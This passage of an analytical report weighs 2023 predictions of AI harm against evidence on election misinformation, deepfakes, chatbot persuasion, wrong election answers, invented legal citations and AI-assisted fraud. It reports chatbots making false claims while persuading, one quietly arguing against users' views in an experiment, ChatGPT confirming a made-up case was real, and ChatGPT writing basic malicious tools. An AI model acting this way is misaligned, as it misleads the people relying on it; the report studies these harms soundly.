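People most often compare the 90% with an estimate from the marketing firm Graphite. In 2025 Graphite took a random sample of more than 65,000 English-language articles of at least 100 words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It ran each one through a detector made by the software company Surfer and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By this measure, AI's share of new articles reached about half in late 2024 and then roughly levelled off.

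In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT existed and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with an OpenAI model. Correcting for both errors lowers a flagged share of 50% to about 48%. This assumes that the detector does as well on every other model and on text that people have edited. Detectors that screened scientific abstracts missed most of the output of some newer models, so the true share could be higher. The share across the whole web could also be lower, because many newspapers with paywalls block Common Crawl.

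Graphite's result is better evidence against the 90% forecast than for it, because half is far below 90% and articles are the kind of content that chatbots produce most easily. A blog post, *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* (2025), nevertheless took the result as evidence that the forecast had been "remarkably prescient". The AI articles are also mostly news updates, how-to guides, reviews and product descriptions, according to a commentary quoted by Lenz, a site that checks claims, and a bland how-to guide isn't misinformation.

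Readers see much less of this material than the share suggests. Graphite classified 86% of the articles it examined from Google's search results as written by people.

### What fact-checkers found

Fact-checks are better evidence of what reached people, since fact-checkers mostly choose claims that are already spreading. In 2024 researchers from Google, Duke University and several fact-checking organisations published a study of about 136,000 fact-checks. AI-made images hardly appeared in them until early 2023. Their number then rose quickly, but they were still a small part of all misleading images. Many of the others, such as real photographs with false captions, took no technical skill to make.

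For the 2024 American election, the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit, collected about a thousand examples of misinformation and found generative AI in about 6% of them. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both figures are below the 10% threshold this report uses to score the fear of a flood of AI misinformation.

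The share has grown since. The European Digital Media Observatory, whose member organisations pool their fact-checks each month, put AI at a few per cent of fact-checks in most months of 2024 and reported new records during 2025. But this share depends on who is still checking. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that Meta and X have scrapped professional fact-checking, though they label some AI content. Meta can therefore no longer repeat its own measurement in the United States.

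### Influence operations

In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert propaganda operations that had used its models, and rated none of them above category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a measure of reach that its investigator Ben Nimmo had devised before joining the company. A category 1 campaign stays inside one community on one platform, a category 4 campaign crosses into mainstream media, and a category 6 campaign provokes violence or a change in government policy. The five operations had links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. Governments that run covert propaganda had seemed likely to gain most from fluent text that was easy to produce.

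In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 invented stories, by seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write the articles (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. This operation is close to what category 4 describes. Nobody has shown how many people read the articles, and small outlets have few readers.

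OpenAI also sees only the people who use its own products. A propaganda unit that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers would never appear in these reports, so the reports show how the operations OpenAI caught performed, but not how many there were in total.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, thinks AI also helps with distribution. She told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that someone can keep making slightly different versions of a post until some get past a platform's moderation (*How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). That is plausible, but a post that gets past moderation still has to attract readers.

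### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

About half the world's population had a chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and officials braced for what The American Prospect (2026) calls an "AI apocalypse". In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected worldwide.

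Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases they examined. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 aimed to improve the material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through AI avatars so that the government could not punish them. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams with fake politicians and 35 were political deception.

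Next they estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or an actor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. In January 2024, a robocall using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The call used one fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million under robocall rules that predated the technology.

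Cheap fakes, misleading media made by ordinary editing or staging, were far more common than AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project's finding that they outnumbered AI content seven to one in the American election. An Indian fact-checker saw about ten times as many cheap and traditionally edited fakes as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. In one Indian video, someone had cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

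This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for the deceptions that reporters noticed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the ones nobody noticed, and 78 cases is a small number for a whole year of elections. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps, but point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, has only 133 entries.

The cost estimate also has a weakness. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake, but ten thousand different ones at $300 each would cost $3 million, and AI removes most of that cost. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that nobody needs ten thousand fakes, because the hard part has always been getting an audience rather than making the fakes. They would add that people who want misinformation can already find plenty that suits their views.

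They also expected the pattern to last. OpenAI partly held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misinformation, and people raised similar alarms before the 2020 American election and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. The feared surge in misinformation did not happen in any of these cases.

### Why the fears looked overblown

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, make the fullest case that people overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections. They break the fear of a flood of AI misinformation into three assumptions: that AI helps people produce false content more than reliable content, that the false content reaches people and holds their attention, and that it then persuades them. They grant the first for the sake of argument and concentrate on the other two.

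Voters in an election year already get more messages than they can take in, so one more false post competes for attention with those messages and with entertainment. Most people also rely on a few news sources they know, so they mostly don't see fakes from unknown accounts. Those sources have a strong reason not to mislead their audiences with AI, because they would lose the trust they depend on if they were caught.

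In their account, demand for misinformation matters more than supply. Research on web use finds that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a small group who look for it. People who dislike vaccines, for example, are much more likely than others to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. More supply adds little unless those people could not already find enough, and there is no sign of that.

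On persuasion, Simon and Altay rely largely on studies of political advertising, which have found very small effects. One experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and had little effect on them.

They limit the argument to broadly democratic countries and allow that AI content could matter more in a "data void", a topic or place about which people can find little other information. Their title also contains the word "yet".

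Reporters who covered the American campaign reached much the same view. Paul Barrett of New York University told PolitiFact that generative AI had not been needed to mislead voters. The AI images that spread most widely illustrated stories already in circulation, such as the false claim by Donald Trump and JD Vance that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

### Better video and a war

The argument was based on the tools of 2024, when a careful viewer could still spot errors such as a hand with six fingers. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generated realistic video with matching speech, and OpenAI released Sora 2 that September.

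Wars create data voids, because people want pictures before journalists can supply them. When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, the fact-checking team BBC Verify found that the three most-watched fake videos had over 100 million views between them, far more exposure than anything in the 2024 databases. However, a view can last a second, and one person can account for many views. Many of the fakes were made with AI, though the BBC also found older footage with false captions.

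In the 2026 war with Iran, the White House posted AI videos to promote the campaign, according to The Express Tribune, while Trump accused Iran of spreading disinformation with AI. Simon and Altay's reassurance depends partly on trusted sources behaving well. A government's supporters trust its accounts and see its posts without help from a bot network. Many of the videos may have been obvious propaganda, though, so they didn't necessarily deceive anyone.

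### The midterms of November 2026

The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 offered a better test, because researchers had counted AI advertisements in both cycles. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, described its method in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). It looks for AI disclaimers, follows up news reports, and has staff flag ads that seem to contain AI visuals. It takes spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact, and calls its totals an undercount because nobody can spot every use of AI.

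| Count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not reported | About $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million |

The 2024 and October figures come from Xinhua, which quotes the project, and the last comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Spending rose more than 3,000-fold, mainly because it started near zero. All political advertising had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads were less than 3% of the total.

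Campaigns held back from using AI in 2024 because they feared voters would punish them for it, but PolitiFact saw signs in 2026 that this fear was fading. As it fades, Kapoor and Narayanan's bottleneck, the difficulty of finding an audience, matters less because campaigns can buy the audience that anonymous propagandists struggle to find. The $187 million spent on running the ads on television and online is the clearest evidence that AI-made political content now reaches ordinary voters.

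Much of that content was not straightforwardly misinformation. The project counts any ad that AI generated or enhanced, and Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) observed that some, such as those for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate, were cartoons that worked more like memes. Others were close to what people feared in 2023. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee ran a realistic video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out old social media posts. He had written the posts but never filmed the video. The words "AI-generated" appeared in easily missed type in a lower corner.

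By September, 69% of the AI ads the project had found lacked an AI disclaimer. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a share above 70%. The true share is probably higher, because one way of finding AI ads is to search for disclaimers.

Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 80% of the AI ads by September and, according to Deck, 90% by the end. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that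 whoever had the most deepfakes would win.

The most persistent false story of the election seems to have owed little to AI. In Open Measures' *After the Vote*, the researcher Jared Holt describes thousands of accounts spreading rumours of fraud on election day by claiming that real power cuts and machine errors were deliberate. On election night, many of the same accounts began calling vote totals statistically implausible. The rumours shrank after Trump said he was willing to accept the results, which suggests that a politician's words did more to stop them than any detection software could have. Brouard and Harper (2026), in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms*, had noted beforehand that election misinformation tends to follow the same pattern every cycle.

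### Small numbers in small places

Critics of the reassuring view argue that a low average can hide serious local harm. Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepted that generative AI had changed the information people see less than first expected, but argued that it could still do damage on a small scale, for instance through a last-minute fake that nobody has time to debunk. The usual example is Slovakia, where a fake recording in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote circulated two days before the September 2023 election. This was during the legal quiet period, when the media could say little about it. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

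Places with few journalists are at greater risk, and counts made in English will understate the problem there. The fake videos around Kosovo's election entered the AI Incident Database only because one editor searched the local press. In a country that size, a few dozen videos could reach a large part of the electorate. This fits the exception Simon and Altay make for data voids, where reliable information is scarce, so they and their critics disagree less than you would think from their headlines. The critics are right that global shares can't rule out local harm, but they have not yet identified an election that an AI fake demonstrably changed.

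Averages across all political content also leave out the harm to people depicted in the fakes. Sexual deepfakes, whose targets include women in politics, can ruin a victim's life even if they don't change any votes.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is real. When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, dishonest people can dismiss real evidence more easily, an advantage the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Michigan airport. The crowd was real, and thousands of people had seen it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Some people argued that the picture was fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane stood at an angle to the crowd.

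Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a scandal about a politician, and some were then told that the politician had called the story misinformation. The false denial raised support when people had only read about the scandal, but did little when they had watched a video of it. The surveys took place before realistic video generators reached the public, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

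In 2024, 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content, according to the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*. That is a far higher rate than the short lists of known deepfakes would suggest, so some of those voters had probably mistaken real pictures for fakes. A review of experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which Simon and Altay cite, found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. If too much scepticism is the usual error, warnings about deepfakes could make it worse.

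The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Chatbots are little help in checking whether content is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material the chatbot had made itself.

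Measuring the harm from people dismissing genuine recordings would take surveys that ask the public the same questions about real footage every year. Counting isn't enough, because a deepfake leaves a file that fact-checkers can examine, while dismissing a real recording leaves no evidence.

### Verdict

AI misinformation did arrive, and AI was clearly the cause of the thousands of automated news sites and the AI political ads, but there was less of it than people said. AI wrote about half of new English-language articles, but these were mostly ordinary web filler that search engines rarely show. Among the misinformation in 2024 fact-checks, AI's share was 6% or less. The big increase in what people saw came in 2025 and 2026, after the election year when most forecasters had expected it. When false stories spread widely, the main causes were usually politicians, partisan accounts and simple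 editing, and AI made the spread a little easier.

The feared flood of AI misinformation therefore came late and was smaller than expected. The 90% forecast was too vague to score, but it was wrong on the nearest measure. It is still unclear whether AI has produced a liar's dividend.

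## Persuasion by AI and false answers from chatbots

People can use chatbots to argue for their side, and ordinary chatbots can mislead users who trust their wrong answers. In 2023 most of the worry was about deliberate persuasion. That October, Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

### Experiments with arguing chatbots

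In most persuasion experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for it, and rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive chat, and the effect is the difference between the groups in percentage points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average chat lasted nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

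People's choices between candidates shifted less. In a study that Nature published in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points". PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* put it at nearly four, but that figure is for likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. Likely Harris voters moved about a point and a half toward Trump.

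Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and two months later it had not recovered. The AI had the better evidence, so the result doesn't show that it could talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily.

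### Facts, true and false

People in 2023 expected a persuasive AI to study each voter and tailor its message. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this and found that giving models people's views and personal details increased their persuasiveness by only 0.43 points. Bigger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. The developer's later training mattered more, since two GPT-4o versions of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

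The most persuasive instruction was to give facts and evidence. Models given that instruction shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

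Accuracy fell as a result. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

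The chatbots' false claims don't seem to be what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more convincing. It probably ran short of true facts as it tried to supply more of them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots in the candidate experiments were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

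### Against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

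The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to a human's pace and message length.

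In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Altman's prediction about persuasion has come true, at least in text. Speech may be different, because 294 words can't be spoken in a second.

### From the laboratory to an election

These experiments pay people to have the conversation. A real campaign first has to get voters to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it:

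average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

One study found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. After adding the cost of getting people's attention, it estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can buy as many advertisements as it can afford, while it is much harder to find large numbers of voters who want to argue with a chatbot.

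*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

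Eight weeks of quiet arguing moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero on that question alone. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the quiet arguing and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the users had seen an argument about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, which raised the share to 60%. But low exposure doesn't explain everything. The instruction raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved by 0.36, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what the researchers found. A passing mention seems to persuade much less than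 a real argument, and the quiet chatbot wrote a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 for the open one.

Users also rated the quietly arguing chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that made its chatbot argue harder would risk losing customers.

Rival messages weaken the effect further. In most of these experiments the control group hears nothing about the issue, whereas voters hear from both sides for months. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots would partly cancel each other out. People in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), though it is hard to say which way that biased the results.

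This doesn't rule out harm. An effect of one point could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and they tested a general-purpose assistant. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters about subjects the campaign chooses, and nobody has published a comparable field test of that.

### Wrong answers to voters

A chatbot can also mislead people without anyone telling it to. Users start the conversation themselves, often to find out what is true. Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* reports that, among polled voters who had used or might use AI for political information, 43% named fact-checking as a purpose.

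Warnings about such errors began in ChatGPT's first year. In December 2023, *Generative AI and elections*, by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, called Microsoft's Bing Chat an unreliable source of information on elections. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* put voters' questions to five models. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

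Later tests differ on how much has improved. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) checked ChatGPT and Google's AI answers against official state sources in two rounds. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit of four chatbots by Forum AI, a company that has experts judge the answers. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, for a total of 900 answers in English.

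| Test | Date | What testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Early 2024 | Inaccurate, by majority vote of the testers | About half |
| States United, first round | Autumn 2025 | Verifiable factual errors | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | Early 2026 | Verifiable factual errors | 0% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
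| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |

The figures differ partly because the tests do. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely, and asked each chatbot each question only once. States United's second round covered three states. Its figure of zero also doesn't reflect omissions, and ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 89% of its lists of people running for governor. Since 2024 the chatbots have probably become more accurate on the basic facts of voting, but no group has repeated one test often enough to say by how much.

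The averages also hide large differences between products and languages. In the June test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a full and accurate answer 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November, which is one day late. Across all six chatbots, 71% of answers in English were full and accurate, compared with 55% in Spanish.

The same researchers also asked leading questions built on false claims, such as rumours about tampered voting machines. The chatbots mostly refuted the claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them. In this test, the chatbots were better at rejecting conspiracy theories than at explaining how to vote.

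### False claims in the news

Chatbots do worse with recent news. NewsGuard regularly asks the ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. The chatbots repeated 18% of these claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Much of the rise came from chatbots answering more often. They declined 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Counting only the prompts they answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard also words a third of its prompts as a propagandist might, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer falsehoods.

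Propaganda can also reach people through these errors. Earlier research by de la Fuente's organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, showed that when a propagandist publishes pages in a data void, chatbots can find and repeat them.

None of these audits measure what users end up believing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in an experiment, after about one in eight British voters had used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. People who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. This is good evidence that chatbots don't make voters more ignorant on the whole, but weaker evidence about whether they mislead someone who needs one exact deadline.

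### Invented citations

The clearest damage from false answers is in the courts. In 2023, two lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, filed a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. That June, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

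Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about such filings. It had an estimated 712 entries in December 2025, about 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. The list grew by about five entries a day in 2026, up from fewer than two a day in 2025, though some additions may be older decisions.

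Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts, with a few exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher. These cases are a tiny share of the millions of filings courts handle each year, but each takes up the time of a judge and an opposing lawyer.

Specialist software has not solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before they answer. Large firms have been caught too. Atherton's batch of incidents from May to July 2026 includes a bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, and an Indian tribunal ruling that reportedly relied on invented precedents.

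Invented references have also appeared in other documents. Atherton's list includes a KPMG report and a South African government white paper. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for an Australian government report that cited nonexistent works. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS, each of which several reviewers had read. Those papers were roughly 1% of the ones GPTZero had checked.

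### Did ordinary error overtake propaganda?

Propagandists struggle to find an audience, but a chatbot's wrong answer reaches someone who asked a question. States United cites a survey in which 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above their search results, which people see without having to choose a chatbot.

Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that conversations about elections or voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, so few wrong answers concern voting. Nobody has documented how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot. But chatbots also give wrong answers on subjects that don't interest propagandists, and courts have already fined people for relying on those answers. No one has yet shown that a chatbot's arguments changed the result of an election.

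### Verdict

Chatbots can now persuade people in text better than expert humans can. They gained that ability within about three years of the first warnings, and in the experiments AI clearly caused the persuasion. The feared harm, large numbers of voters being swayed without noticing, has not appeared. The one long field test found an effect of about a point, but nobody has measured the effect of campaigns texting voters with AI, so the worry about persuasion is unsettled.

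The worry about false answers came true. ChatGPT gave them from its release, as OpenAI had warned. AI was the direct cause, though lawyers and officials who didn't check their references share the blame. The problem has grown every year in the courts. Elsewhere the errors are common, but the harm they do is mostly unmeasured. On present evidence, ordinary errors have become a more urgent problem with chatbots than propaganda.

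## Fraud and hacking with AI

In 2023 police expected ChatGPT to help criminals commit fraud and break into computers and networks. The evidence since then differs so much between the two that they need separate verdicts.

### What Europol expected

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), a report dated 27 March, is an early statement of the worry. The police agency's specialists in organised crime, terrorism and cybercrime had held workshops on how criminals could abuse the chatbot. When GPT-4 came out that month, they checked it too. Every misuse they had found still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced.

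Europol started with phishing, in which a criminal tries to get a password or payment by posing as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank or employer. People had often spotted phishing emails by their bad spelling and grammar, but Europol expected chatbots to help even criminals with only basic English avoid those mistakes. Scammers could also use chatbots to imitate a particular person's style and write far more messages. Europol expected propaganda to become easier to produce as well.

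Europol's main point about computer crime was that ChatGPT reduced the skill needed to commit it. The chatbot could already write simple malicious tools, so a person with no technical knowledge could attack someone's system, and more advanced criminals could refine or automate their methods. Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT said was already on the internet, but beginners could learn faster by asking it follow-up questions.

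The warning had no numbers and no date beyond "the near future". Europol made one forecast specific enough to check, that "dark LLMs" (chatbots without safeguards that criminals would offer to each other) might become "a key criminal business model of the future".

The first real examples were already almost three months old. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), posted by the Israeli security company on 6 January, describes examples from hacking forums. One member had used ChatGPT to recreate a program that copies documents from a victim's computer and sends them to the attacker. Another had posted an encryption script that could have become ransomware with some repairs, and said it was the first script he had written. Sergey Shykevich, a threat intelligence manager at the company, told SC Media that he had not expected to see malicious tools within two or three weeks.

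Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" and stressed that many of the people using ChatGPT this way had no development skills. The man with the encryption script had none, but he already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. The member with the document-stealing program had shared hacking tools before. Neither case shows ChatGPT turning an ordinary person into a hacker. Others on the forums had more modest plans, such as selling AI-made art on Etsy or getting ChatGPT to write short e-books.

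### The FBI's count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime, most of them American. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to count AI separately.

| Measure | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
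| Losses to business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Losses to romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Number of phishing complaints | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Number of ransomware complaints | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a transfer. Complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This is mainly because investment scams account for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI.

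These figures probably miss much of the crime that involved AI. Victims can report only what they notice, and nobody can tell from a fluent email whether a chatbot wrote it. Europol thought ChatGPT would help phishing more than any other crime, yet only one phishing complaint in 240 mentions AI. The share of phishing emails that involved a chatbot by 2025 was probably much higher.

The FBI similarly argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows how many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. But the gap would be just as wide if most of the scammers had worked without AI. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams with trafficked people as forced labour, so they had cheap writers long before ChatGPT.

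The count may also include cases in which nobody used AI. The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake investment scheme that promised profits from an AI trading program would count, even if the program never existed. Investment scams make up most of the AI losses, and 74% of those losses involve cryptocurrency, where such promises are common. The FBI doesn't say how many of the complaints are about scams that used the promise of AI to attract victims.

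Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one crime type, but the AI complaints listed by type come to 13,496, about 8,900 short of the total for AI complaints. The losses listed by type also fall about $95 million short of their total. The FBI gives no reason for either gap.

The FBI's data are consistent with AI having played a part in about 22% of complaints, or in about 1%. The higher figure assumes that victims notice only one AI-assisted scam in ten and that every label is correct. The lower figure assumes that victims always notice, but that half the labels refer to scams that used AI only as bait.

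The long-run trend gives a rough check on the size of AI's effect. Reported losses rose about 145% from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, before ChatGPT could have mattered. They rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, so percentage growth was not faster after chatbots arrived. But the early years were unusual because the pandemic had pushed a lot of spending online, and the two largest annual increases in dollars were in 2024 and 2025.

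Phishing is the only category whose trend resembles what Europol described. Losses rose from $19 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025. Better-written messages could explain this elevenfold rise, but so could a change in how criminals used stolen passwords. Phishing still accounts for only about 1% of all reported losses.

### A fake meeting

The best-documented deepfake payment fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee who handled payments received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then set up a video call with convincing deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts,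 and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

Hong Kong police concluded that everyone else on the call was fake. The police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings and used AI to imitate the voices. Arup, which confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, said that nobody had broken into its systems.

The Arup case is stronger evidence than most that AI made a fraud succeed, because the employee doubted the written message but trusted the video. It is weak evidence about the scale of AI fraud. Businesses that reported business email compromise to the FBI in 2025 and mentioned AI lost $30 million in total, so a single fraud the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that figure. Businesses lost about a hundred times as much to email fraud overall that year, so most of these criminals evidently still succeed without staging a fake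 video meeting.

### How well AI phishing works

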